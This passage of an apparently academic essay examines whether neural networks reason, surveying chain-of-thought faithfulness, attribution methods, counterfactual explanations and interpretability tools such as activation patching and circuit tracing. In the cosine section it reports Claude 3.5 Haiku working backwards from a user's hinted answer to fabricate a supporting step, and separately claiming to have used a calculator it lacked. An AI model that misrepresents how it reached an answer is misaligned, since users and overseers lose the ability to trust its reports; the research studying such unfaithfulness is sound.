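The model trained on swapped steps solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but its accuracy fell as the problems grew longer. At fifteen operations, it did little better than a program that always answers zero, which would score about 15%. The theory of written steps predicts this decline, because a short calculation fits into the network's layers, but a long one needs somewhere to store intermediate results, and steps from another problem do not provide that.

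The written steps may have mattered less for the mazes because a model gives its answer as a path, move by move. Each move becomes part of its input, so it can do some of the serial work while answering. The answer to an arithmetic problem is a single number, which leaves little room for such work.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on lightly scrambled steps. It was almost as accurate as the model trained on correct steps, although none of its written steps passed the check. But a scrambled sentence may still contain the right numbers, so a step that fails a strict check can still carry a result. With heavier scrambling, accuracy on the fifteen-operation problems dropped to 74.9%.

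### Kambhampati's position and the replies

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, urge researchers to stop treating intermediate text as reasoning or thinking. They accept that it improves answers but deny that it leads to the answer in any logically interpretable way that a reader can rely on. In their view, a model writes "aha" and "wait a minute" because people write such things in the texts it learned from.

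They point out that training that rewards only correct answers need not improve the steps. In one of the maze experiments, such training raised the share of valid paths from 56% to 89%, but the share of those paths that came with a valid record fell from 81% to 43%. A long chain also doesn't mean that the problem was hard. A transformer trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long records for an empty grid, where the search is trivial, and in many cases reached the length limit.

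Their own suggestion, which they call speculative, is that a model learns to add whatever text makes a correct answer more likely. For a task *T*, there may be an addition *A* such that

*P*(the model solves *T*, given *T* + *A*) > *P*(the model solves *T*, given *T* alone).

In this formula, *A* does not have to make sense to people. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that it is like mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

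However, the formula is compatible with reasoning. If *T* is the question whether 391 is prime, adding "17 × 23 = 391" makes the correct answer more likely by giving a reason for it. Whether the added text only triggers recall depends on how it raises the probability.

Training models on swapped records does not settle whether ordinary models base their answers on their written steps. A model trained only on irrelevant steps has to learn to manage without their content. Its success shows that a model *can* do without meaningful steps on some tasks, but a model trained on relevant steps may still use their content. Experiments that change the written steps of an already trained model test this more directly. Changing the steps changed the outputs in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) and in the studies by Scalena and colleagues and by Jia and colleagues.

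Kambhampati could answer that a different mumble triggers a different memory. One could tell the explanations apart by checking whether the new answer follows from the altered step. If someone changes 13 to 15 in the triangle problem and the model answers 32, it has used the number. Jia and Mu report a similar result. Words from the planted error reappeared more often in continuations that went wrong than in those that recovered, so the model seems to have used the error rather than merely become confused.

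Models with 124 or 380 million weights are tiny compared with those that solve research problems, and researchers on both sides told Quanta Magazine that findings about small models may not carry over to larger ones. Kambhampati's group used small models because a program can check every step they write, whereas nobody can reliably check the pages of loose English that DeepSeek-R1 produces for a simple question. The group also reports broadly similar maze results from a pretrained model with 8 billion weights.

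Some evidence from larger models suggests that the style of the text is not mere imitation. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that "aha" cannot mark a sudden realisation, because the model has no internal state that changes. But Boppana and colleagues found that such expressions, along with changes of direction, occurred almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large shift in the likely answer, though they could not show that the two reliably happened at the same point. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that the length of models' chains varied with fine details of a problem, such as carrying in arithmetic, in much the same way as human effort. The match was closer in larger models, which is surprising if the text has nothing to do with solving the problem.

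Puduppully and colleagues conclude, more modestly than Kambhampati's position paper, that a correct answer does not guarantee valid steps, especially on problems harder than those in training. They write that their results do not mean that "chain-of-thought does not matter", and that an invalid chain does not rule out useful reasoning inside the network. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers from a model trained only on valid steps came with invalid ones. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, similarly found that a chain's faithfulness was only weakly and inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct.

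### When the text does the work

The written steps are most plausibly the grounds of an answer when the problem requires more sequential steps than the network can carry out in one pass, and changing a written result changes the answer accordingly. The steps then meet the conditions of causal relevance and causal dependence. Like the factor-finder's scratch paper, they are both part of the work and a record of it. A defender of the explainability requirement could accept such an answer as reasoned, at least as far as the written steps go.

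The chain of written steps may still be incomplete. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal features active when five models answered directly with those active when they answered after writing a chain. Removing the features common to both made the answer much less likely, while removing the same number of other features had almost no effect. Some of the shared features, however, did not correspond to anything in the written text.

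A chain of thought also leaves out steps. If a model writes that 13 does not divide 391 and then tries 17, the text does not show how the network calculated the remainder or why it went on to 17 rather than stopping. The factor-finder's scratch paper has similar gaps, and most people would still count the division as reasoning. But someone who thinks every inference needs grounds that someone can give will also ask for the grounds of these smaller steps, which the chain of thought does not include.

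## What feature attribution and counterfactual explanations can show

Many networks, such as those that score loan applications or label photographs, produce an output without writing out any steps, so researchers have to find the grounds for that output in some other way. *Feature attribution* scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been higher".

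### Scoring the parts of an input

In 2013 Karen Simonyan and colleagues applied an early gradient-based attribution method to image networks. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one part of the input changes very slightly. If the score for "bird" rises by 0.002 when a pixel gets brighter by 0.001, the gradient for that pixel is 2. A *saliency map* shows the gradients for all the pixels as a picture, with bright areas where the output is most sensitive to changes in the pixels.

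Gradients can miss things that mattered. A network may be so sure of seeing a bird that no tiny change makes a difference, and the map is then blank even if the feathers decided the answer. *Integrated gradients*, a method from 2017, addresses this by starting from a baseline, such as a black image, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the score of input *i* as

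(*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + *α*(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*,

where *f* is the network's output, *x* the real input and *b* the baseline.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, needs no access to the inside of the network. Fleisher describes how it would explain the rejection of a loan application:

1. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with a different salary, debt or credit score. For a photograph, it would cover parts of the picture with grey.
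2. It runs the network on every copy.
3. It fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. It reports the weights in the formula as the importance of each feature.

In one well-known case, a network could tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. LIME showed that the network was responding to snow in the background, which happened to appear in the training photographs of wolves.

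Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The idea is to start from the baseline, switch the inputs to their real values one at a time, and record how much the output changes when it is input *i*'s turn. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders:

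*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The total number of inputs is *n*, the number in the set is |*S*|, and *v*(*S*) is the output when the inputs in *S* have their real values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

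### Three rules with the same scores

Suppose a lender's software considers only whether an applicant has a steady job and whether they have savings, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It outputs an approval score between 0 and 1. It might follow any of these rules:

| Rule | Neither | Job only | Savings only | Job and savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accept either | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
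| Take the average | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

An applicant with a job and savings scores 1 under every rule. If the baseline is an applicant with neither, the Shapley value of the job is

½ [*v*(job) − *v*(neither)] + ½ [*v*(both) − *v*(savings)].

- Require both: ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = ½.
- Accept either: ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½.
- Take the average: ½ (½ − 0) + ½ (1 − ½) = ½.

Savings also get ½ every time. Each rule treats the two inputs alike, so their Shapley values must be equal. Shapley values also always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, a property called *completeness*, and here that difference is 1. The scores show that the job and the savings counted equally, but not which rule the software followed.

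LIME gives the same scores if it weights the four combinations equally. Integrated gradients also give the same scores if the rules are written as the smooth formulas *xy*, *x* + *y* − *xy* and (*x* + *y*)/2. The plain gradients of these formulas differ for this applicant (1, 0 and ½), but the 0 for "accept either" suggests that neither the job nor the savings mattered.

A single counterfactual question can distinguish the rules. What would the score have been if the applicant had savings but no job? The answer is 0 if the software requires both, 1 if it accepts either and ½ if it takes the average. The Shapley calculation includes this number, as *v*(savings), but it can't be recovered from the averaged result. The choice of question matters, because an applicant with neither a job nor savings would score 0 under every rule.

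### Finding the smallest change

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that people should receive counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. The usual method is to search for the smallest change to the real input that would produce the desired result.

Suppose a bank's software approves a loan if the applicant's income minus twice their debts is at least $10,000. An applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $12,000 reaches only $6,000. An income of $34,000 would have been enough, and so would debts of $10,000. Both explanations are true, but neither states the rule, and which change is "smaller" depends on how one compares a dollar of income with a dollar of debt.

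Anyone who can run the software can check a counterfactual explanation by submitting the altered application. Most explanations people give of their own conclusions can't be checked this way. But each counterfactual describes only one other case, so it takes many to determine a rule with more than a few inputs.

### Maps that ignored the network

Saliency maps became popular partly because they looked right. A map for a photograph of a bird would show the bird's outline, and it was natural to assume that the network had used that outline. Adebayo and colleagues tested this assumption in 2018 by altering networks and checking whether the maps changed. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In another, they trained networks on data with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the labels and did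 no better than guessing on new images.

Maps of plain gradients changed as the weights were randomized, as they should. Maps from a variant called guided backpropagation hardly changed even when every weight was random, so they could not have shown what the network had learned. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. With integrated gradients, which pixels counted for or against the answer soon bore no relation to the original map, but people could still make out the bird.

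A later study, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the results depended on the task. Guided backpropagation passed on images constructed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. So a failed check on one set of images does not prove that a method is useless everywhere. The original tests still showed that a convincing saliency map is no evidence that the explanation is correct.

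### What attribution scores provably cannot tell

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on SHAP, integrated gradients and every other method that is complete and linear. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input's score depends only on its own contribution.

The simplest case has one input. Suppose a network's approval score is 0.3 at the baseline income of $20,000 and 0.7 at an applicant's income of $50,000. Completeness requires attributing the whole difference, 0.4, to income. The attribution is the same whether the approval score keeps rising with income or peaks at $45,000 and then falls, so the applicant cannot learn from this attribution whether earning more would help.

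The theorem generalises this. Someone who uses only the scores to judge whether raising an input would raise or lower the output can do no better than a coin flip in the worst case. Their probability of recognising a model whose output rises and their probability of recognising one whose output falls, each taken for the least favourable model of its kind, add up to at most 1, and a coin flip already achieves ½ + ½ = 1. The proof assumes that the baseline includes cases some way from the input in question and that the models can take a wide range of shapes, as ordinary neural networks can.

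A score of zero can be just as misleading. Søgaard describes a small decision tree that outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. If the baseline is a blue box, the Shapley values of a red cylinder's colour and shape are both ½ (−1) + ½ (1) = 0, even though changing either one alone would change the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets, since attribution methods might work better on real networks than in the worst cases of a proof. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of them. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. Changing the input many times and observing the output worked reliably. For example, about 20,000 runs would detect a network's response to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time without false alarms,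 provided that the output never changes faster than the input. Counterfactual questions are answered by running the network, so the theorem is no objection to them.

Feature attribution is also limited when inputs tend to go together, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. If a lender trains the same kind of model twice with different random starting points, one model may rely more on income and the other more on the debt ratio. A ranking of the inputs must then either change between models or be wrong about one of them, unless it ranks the two inputs as tied. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this into a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it ranks every input). They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. This matters to a lender who must tell applicants the main reason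 for a refusal. But it does not show that the explanation of any one model is wrong, since the two models may in fact rely on different inputs.

### Recent evaluations

Current methods still give uneven results. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image networks. A method that located the object in a picture well for one network often did so poorly for another. Between networks, the rankings of the methods had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In a stricter test of six methods, none put more than 60% of its total score on the object, compared with 18% for a random map. An accurate map can also score low if the network relies on the background, as the wolf classifier did on snow.

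A better test is to change the scored features and compare the effects with the scores. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features inside a language model. The correlation between a feature's score and the size of its effect was only about 0.26, and the scores barely predicted the effect's direction.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also points out that researchers measure faithfulness in ways that can disagree. Some researchers remove the highest-scoring inputs and see how far the output falls, while others keep only those inputs and see how much of the output remains. Under the rule "accept either", the applicant's score stays at 1 when the job is removed, so the job looks irrelevant, but it also stays at 1 when only the job is kept, so the job looks like all that mattered.

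Attribution is more faithful when it accounts for how a system works. A method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces the prompt's influence through the words a language model generates before its answer. It was more faithful than simpler versions of the same methods in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, by 11% on average.

### Whether a simplified model can explain a system

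LIME explains a network with a second, much simpler model. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such explanations "must be wrong". If the simple model matched the network perfectly, people could use it instead. If it matches 90% of the time, users cannot tell which 10% of its explanations are wrong.

Even an approximation that closely matches a system's outputs may rely on different features, as Peters's example of age and ethnicity showed. Rudin gives the real example of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race and accused the program of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. Saliency maps, by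 contrast, leave out too much. In one case, a picture's map of the evidence for a husky was nearly the same as its map of the evidence for a flute.

Rudin therefore recommends models that people can follow from the start. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information.

Fleisher calls this line of criticism the rationalisation objection and reconstructs it as follows:

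1. The explaining model does not compute the same function as the original.
2. It does not match the original's outputs perfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably gives no significant understanding.
4. So these methods give no significant understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because science is full of useful models with both faults. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, falsely treats gas molecules as if they never affected one another, and its predictions are only roughly right, but students still learn something about gases from it. Its falsehoods, or *idealisations*, keep the law simple and show what can be ignored. LIME likewise replaces a huge calculation with a short formula and greys out the parts of a picture that made little difference. Fleisher concedes that different methods often disagree about the same decision and that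 successful uses may be rare so far, and claims only that a simplified model can in principle explain a network.

Fleisher is right that a false model can explain, but an idealisation helps only if what it leaves out doesn't bear on the question. The ideal gas law ignores attraction between molecules, so it can't help someone who wants to understand that attraction. LIME represents every system as one that adds up weighted inputs, even a system that requires both a job and savings. This may not matter to an applicant who wants to know what the bank looked at, but it matters to someone asking whether the system reasons, because they want to know how it got from its inputs to its output.

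Researchers have since applied Rudin's alternative to language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs trained to be interpretable. The score of each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from labelled concepts, such as "sports" or "formal tone", plus a remainder that the labels do not cover. Its average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The objection that the explanation is a separate model does not apply to Steerling-8B, because the sum is part of how it chooses its words. But the sum explains only the step from concepts to words. The layers of an ordinary transformer determine how active each concept is, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole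 model.

### Why dependence is not enough

These methods can show that an output depended on something, which is useful evidence about its grounds. If a bank says its software refused an applicant for lack of savings, but more savings would have made no difference, the bank's claim is very probably false. LIME's finding about the snow similarly refuted the idea that the network recognised wolves by their features.

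But a conclusion depends on its trigger in both inference and association. Boghossian's depressive would not have thought about the world's suffering if he had not thought about how much fun he was having, and someone who infers that the streets are wet would not have done so without believing that it rained. A perfect attribution method would give both the thought about fun and the belief about rain high scores, and both counterfactuals would be true. LIME's result for the wolf classifier is just as ambiguous, because the classifier might have linked snow directly to the label "wolf" or combined the snow with other evidence about where the animal lived.

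People tend to overlook this gap because they fill it in themselves. When someone says the streets are wet "because it rained", the listener assumes the speaker understands how rain makes streets wet. A list of attribution scores can lead people to assume the same kind of understanding in a network, with much less evidence for it.

Asking more counterfactual questions narrows the possibilities, but it cannot distinguish between systems that behave identically. The factor-finder answers that 391 is not prime and would have answered "prime" had the last digit been 7, but so would anyone using a table that includes 391 and 397. Integrated gradients are implementation invariant, which means that two networks with the same output for every possible input always get the same scores. Exact Shapley values and counterfactual explanations share this property because they depend only on which inputs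 lead to which outputs. These methods would therefore give the same explanation of Block's table machine as of a person who gave the same replies.

Feature attribution and counterfactual explanations can even fail to identify the grounds for a decision. Suppose two programs both accept applicants who have either a job or savings. One checks for a job first and approves the application at once if it finds one, while the other checks for savings first. If an applicant has both, the first program approves the application because of the job and the second because of the savings. Yet the programs give the same output for every possible applicant, so each input gets a Shapley value of ½ in both, and every counterfactual question has the same answer.

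Defenders of the behavioural view can accept all this. Under the process view, however, the two programs differ in what they based their answers on, and finding that difference requires evidence about the steps between input and output.

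## What analysis of a network's internal workings can show

An engineer could tell those two lending programs apart by reading their code, because the first never checks an applicant's savings once it has found that the applicant has a job. A neural network has no labelled steps to read. Researchers have only its activations, and they must work out which of these, if any, function as steps.

Methods for analyzing a network's internal workings differ in how much they can show. Probing shows that a network's activations contain a piece of information, and activation patching shows that the network uses it. With causal abstraction and circuit tracing, researchers go further and try to match a whole procedure to the network.

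### Whether information is present and whether the network uses it

Suppose a network answers that 391 is not prime, and researchers suspect that it divided by 17. They can run the network on thousands of other numbers, record its activations and train a probe to predict from the activations whether each number is divisible by 17. If the probe also succeeds on numbers it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information.

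However, the probe may have done the division itself. The activations probably also contain the number, and a powerful enough probe could learn to divide it by 17. Researchers therefore often use simple probes, which can only add up weighted activations. Even a simple probe cannot show that the information affected the answer.

To find out whether a network uses a pattern that a probe has found in its activations, researchers have to change the pattern and watch the output. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes how researchers did this with a network trained on the board game Othello. A probe had found the pattern of activations for a black piece on the square e4. When the researchers changed it to the pattern for a white piece, the network made moves that suited a white piece there.

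*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a network into another. In the prime-number example, researchers would run the network on 391 and on 397, which is prime. They would then copy the activations that seem to record divisibility by 17 from the 391 run into the 397 run. If the network then called 397 "not prime" and gave 17 as a divisor, its answer would be false, but those activations would be acting as the result of a division.

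The method in *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also measures the size of the effect. Researchers run a model normally on a question, then run it again after adding random noise to the words that name the question's subject. They copy one activation from the noisy run into the normal one and calculate

effect = *P*(correct answer in the normal run) − *P*(correct answer after the copying).

If the probability falls from 90% to 30%, that activation has an effect of 60 percentage points.

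Altering a network's internals can affect its output more narrowly than it first appears. Chalmers discusses work by Meng and colleagues, who traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to a middle layer of a language model. After they altered that layer, the model placed the tower in Rome and advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. Someone who believed the tower was in Rome could connect the tower to Rome and Rome to the tower, so the alteration may have changed a one-way link from the tower to its location rather than a belief.

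Patching one part of a network at a time can also miss work that many parts share. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) studied a small model on simple word problems. They took activations from attention heads, the components that move information between words, in runs where the model wrote out its steps, and copied them into runs where it answered directly. Copying from one head did little, but copying from many at once moved the model towards the answer it gave after writing the steps. Random activations did not. Copying shows only that the heads carry enough information to shift the answer, so Dura and colleagues also switched them off, and the model's accuracy fell.

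### Matching a whole procedure to the network

A network might use the fact that 17 divides 391 without following the factor-finder's method. *Causal abstraction* tests a complete hypothesis about the network's method. Researchers write down a procedure, match each of its steps to some of the network's activations, and check whether the network responds to changes as the procedure would.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task in which a network sees two pairs of items and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible procedure is:

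1. Check whether the left pair matches.
2. Check whether the right pair matches.
3. Answer "yes" if the two results agree.

For the items A A B B, both pairs match, so the answer is "yes". For C D E E, the left pair does not match. Researchers take the activations that supposedly hold the left result for C D E E and copy them into the run on A A B B. The procedure would now have "no match" on the left and "match" on the right, so it would answer "no". If the network also switches to "no", it passes this test. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

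Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that describes a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. An account of a network's grounds for an output must therefore pass causal tests to count as faithful by their definition.

Causal abstraction needs a hypothesis to start from, and circuit tracing is a way to find one. In a language model, single units often do several unrelated jobs, so a map of the units would be hard to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this as follows:

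1. They train a second network to imitate part of each layer of the model, using millions of *internal features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these stand for a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
2. They label the features by looking at the texts that activate them.
3. For one prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature pushes later features and the answer. They add error terms for whatever the second network fails to reproduce.
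4. They drop the weak connections and group similar features, which leaves a diagram of the main steps.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or boost some features, and check whether the others change as the diagram predicts.

The last step is essential because the diagram describes the imitation, which might reach the same answer in a different way.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

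In the diagram, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", a word that is not in the prompt. Features for "capital" activate others that promote saying the name of a capital. The two paths meet in features that promote "Austin". The researchers then intervened in the model itself:

- When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened but "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals.
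- When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.
- When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The way the model reached its answer looks like an inference because it went through an intermediate conclusion relevant to the question. When the researchers changed that conclusion, the model gave the answer that followed from the new one.

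A chain of associations could also pass the last test. If salt makes someone think of pepper, and pepper of sneezing, then replacing the thought of pepper with the thought of sugar will change where the chain ends. The second intervention counts against a simple chain, because "Texas" did not lead to a capital without the features that prompt the model to name one. But the model might have a separate link for each state, such as one from "Texas" and "capital" together to "Austin" and another from "California" and "capital" to "Sacramento". Such links could count as inference under the account in *Literal Perceptual Inference*, since they tend to lead from truths to truths. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would require a rule that applies regardless of subject matter, which the experiment does not show. In some swaps that brought in places other than American states, the researchers had to boost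 the new features more strongly, so the pathway may be partly specialised.

The diagram also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", which look like an ordinary association between two Texan cities. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied, including sums. So there may be no single answer to whether the model inferred or associated its output, even for one word. A person can likewise half remember that the answer is Austin while working it out.

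### A cosine problem solved backwards

In the second case, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it cannot do directly. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and got 4.

The written steps don't reveal this, because the cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, and 0.8 could pass for a rounded result. The diagram shows the "4" from the user's hint and the "5" from the next step leading to the 0.8. The model had divided the suggested answer by 5 and presented the result as the cosine. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the hint, the model wrote steps that led to the new number.

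The researchers compared this with two other prompts. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model did compute the root of 64, and it still reached the right answer when a hint suggested a different one. When asked for the cosine without a hint, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the diagram showed no calculation. These cases resemble the factor-finder and the guesser respectively, although the researchers could not rule out that their method missed a calculation in the second.

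The hinted answer is a rationalisation because the page presents 0.8 as the ground for 4, when the network derived 0.8 from 4. The network went from "the answer should be 4" and "the next step multiplies by 5" to "this step should be 0.8", which is correct arithmetic and passes much the same tests as the Dallas case. If the step from "Texas" to "Austin" was an inference, this one probably was too, so an unfaithful explanation can be a product of reasoning. It would be an inference about what to write, though, and not about the cosine.

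### How much the tracing leaves out

Both cases are successes the researchers chose to present. Lindsey and colleagues report gaining satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even their successful studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely their imitations matched the original models. Their largest imitation of an 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next word in only half of a set of test cases that excluded the easiest words. The imitation of Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. In one representative diagram for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error terms that nobody can interpret. One layer after an intervention, the effects in the imitation and the original were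 fairly similar, but the differences grew with each further layer.

The method also takes as given the model's *attention*, the pattern that determines which earlier words each word draws information from, so it can leave out the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The diagram showed that the model answered "B" because something had marked B as the correct option, but not how the model had picked out 1945. In the cosine case, the diagram likewise does not show why the model drew on the hint.

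The method misses many steps, so a step's absence from a diagram is weak evidence that the network did not take it. On the process view, most of these outputs remain unclassified. If an output counts as reasoning only once researchers can state its grounds, about three quarters of these outputs do not yet count.

### Several procedures that fit one network

Better tools might not settle which procedure a network follows. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on simple logical tasks so that they could search exhaustively for explanations. One network had two inputs and two layers of three units, and had to output 1 if exactly one input was 1. One procedure for this task checks for "A or B, but not both", and another checks for "A without B, or B without A".

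Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of the network that could each do the task alone. On average, there were 536 ways to read the units in each part as logical operations such as "and" and "or". That makes about 45,500 explanations, most of which conflict. The researchers also started from two candidate procedures and looked for activations that matched their steps. Both procedures passed every test in which activations were swapped between inputs, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

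Larger networks had more explanations. The median number found by the first method rose from 38 with two units per layer to 910,000 with five. The number fell when a network learned several tasks at once, though only up to four tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ from such toy networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

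Matching a procedure to a network requires a map from the network's activations to the procedure's steps, and researchers usually allow only linear maps, which are fairly simple. Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on the map's complexity, any procedure for a task fits any network that performs it, under assumptions such as that no layer loses information about the input. They also tested untrained language models with random weights, which could not do the task of completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". These models still matched a sensible procedure for choosing the name in 100% of swaps.

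The complicated map was performing the computation itself, just as a powerful probe can do the division itself. An elaborate enough code can turn a shopping list into a proof, but the proof then comes from the code. Allowing only linear maps prevents this, and in these experiments linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. But that restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some concepts in other ways.

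This objection applies less to the Dallas result than it may seem. Lindsey and colleagues obtained their features by imitating the model on general text, not by fitting a map to make the swaps succeed. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they could not have adjusted the labels to produce "Sacramento".

When conflicting explanations fit the same network, one response, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is that an explanation need only help people predict and control the network. That may satisfy an engineer, but two conflicting accounts of the network's grounds for an output cannot both be complete and correct. The conflict may not affect whether the network reasons, however. If every procedure that fits combines the inputs through intermediate results, the network reached its output in steps, whichever procedure it used. The conflict is a serious problem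 for the process view only where one fitting account describes an inference and another describes a stored answer.

### Models that reason without writing

Some experimental models carry out their intermediate steps without text. Such a model feeds its own activations back in as the next input, instead of generating a word and feeding that back in. Researchers call these activations *latent thoughts*. There is no chain of thought to read, so analyzing the activations is the only way to find the grounds for the model's output.

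Earlier studies reported that the latent thoughts were readable. In Coconut, a model that had to follow links through a graph, they seemed to hold several possible routes at once and then narrow them down. In another model, CODI, they seemed to contain the intermediate results of arithmetic problems.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, looked for the same patterns in comparison models. One of these had the same training schedule as Coconut, but received fixed filler tokens in place of its own activations. It showed the same narrowing of routes, and its activations contained even more of the intermediate arithmetic results than CODI's. The patterns therefore did not come specifically from feeding activations back in. Aswal and colleagues also removed the latent thoughts to see whether accuracy fell:

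| Model | Graph task, with thoughts | Graph task, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut with altered training schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Filler tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On the graph task, Coconut did just as well without the thoughts that had looked like a search. Those thoughts may still have contributed to the answer when present, because a network may have a second route that takes over when the first is removed. So Aswal and colleagues also ran the models on altered prompts and patched in the thoughts from the original prompts. On the graph task, this did not restore the original answer at all. On arithmetic, patching in all the thoughts at once restored much of the original behaviour in Coconut and CODI.

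Aswal and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". The arithmetic results suggest that a model can depend on intermediate steps that nobody has managed to read, which the process view allows for, but they do not show that those steps are inferences. The models were also small, most of them based on GPT-2. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) warns that much of the evidence on how models reason internally comes from toy models and artificial tasks.

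### Results on newer models

The strongest evidence from a large commercial model comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for internal representations that dispose the model to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer they calculated

*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*,

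where *h* stands for the activations at that layer for one word of a text, and *h*′ for the final activations at that word or a later one. They averaged over a thousand texts, because the gradient for a single text would also reflect the particular use of a concept there. Combining *J* with the model's output weights gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The top-scoring words are those that the activations would, on average, lead the model to say.

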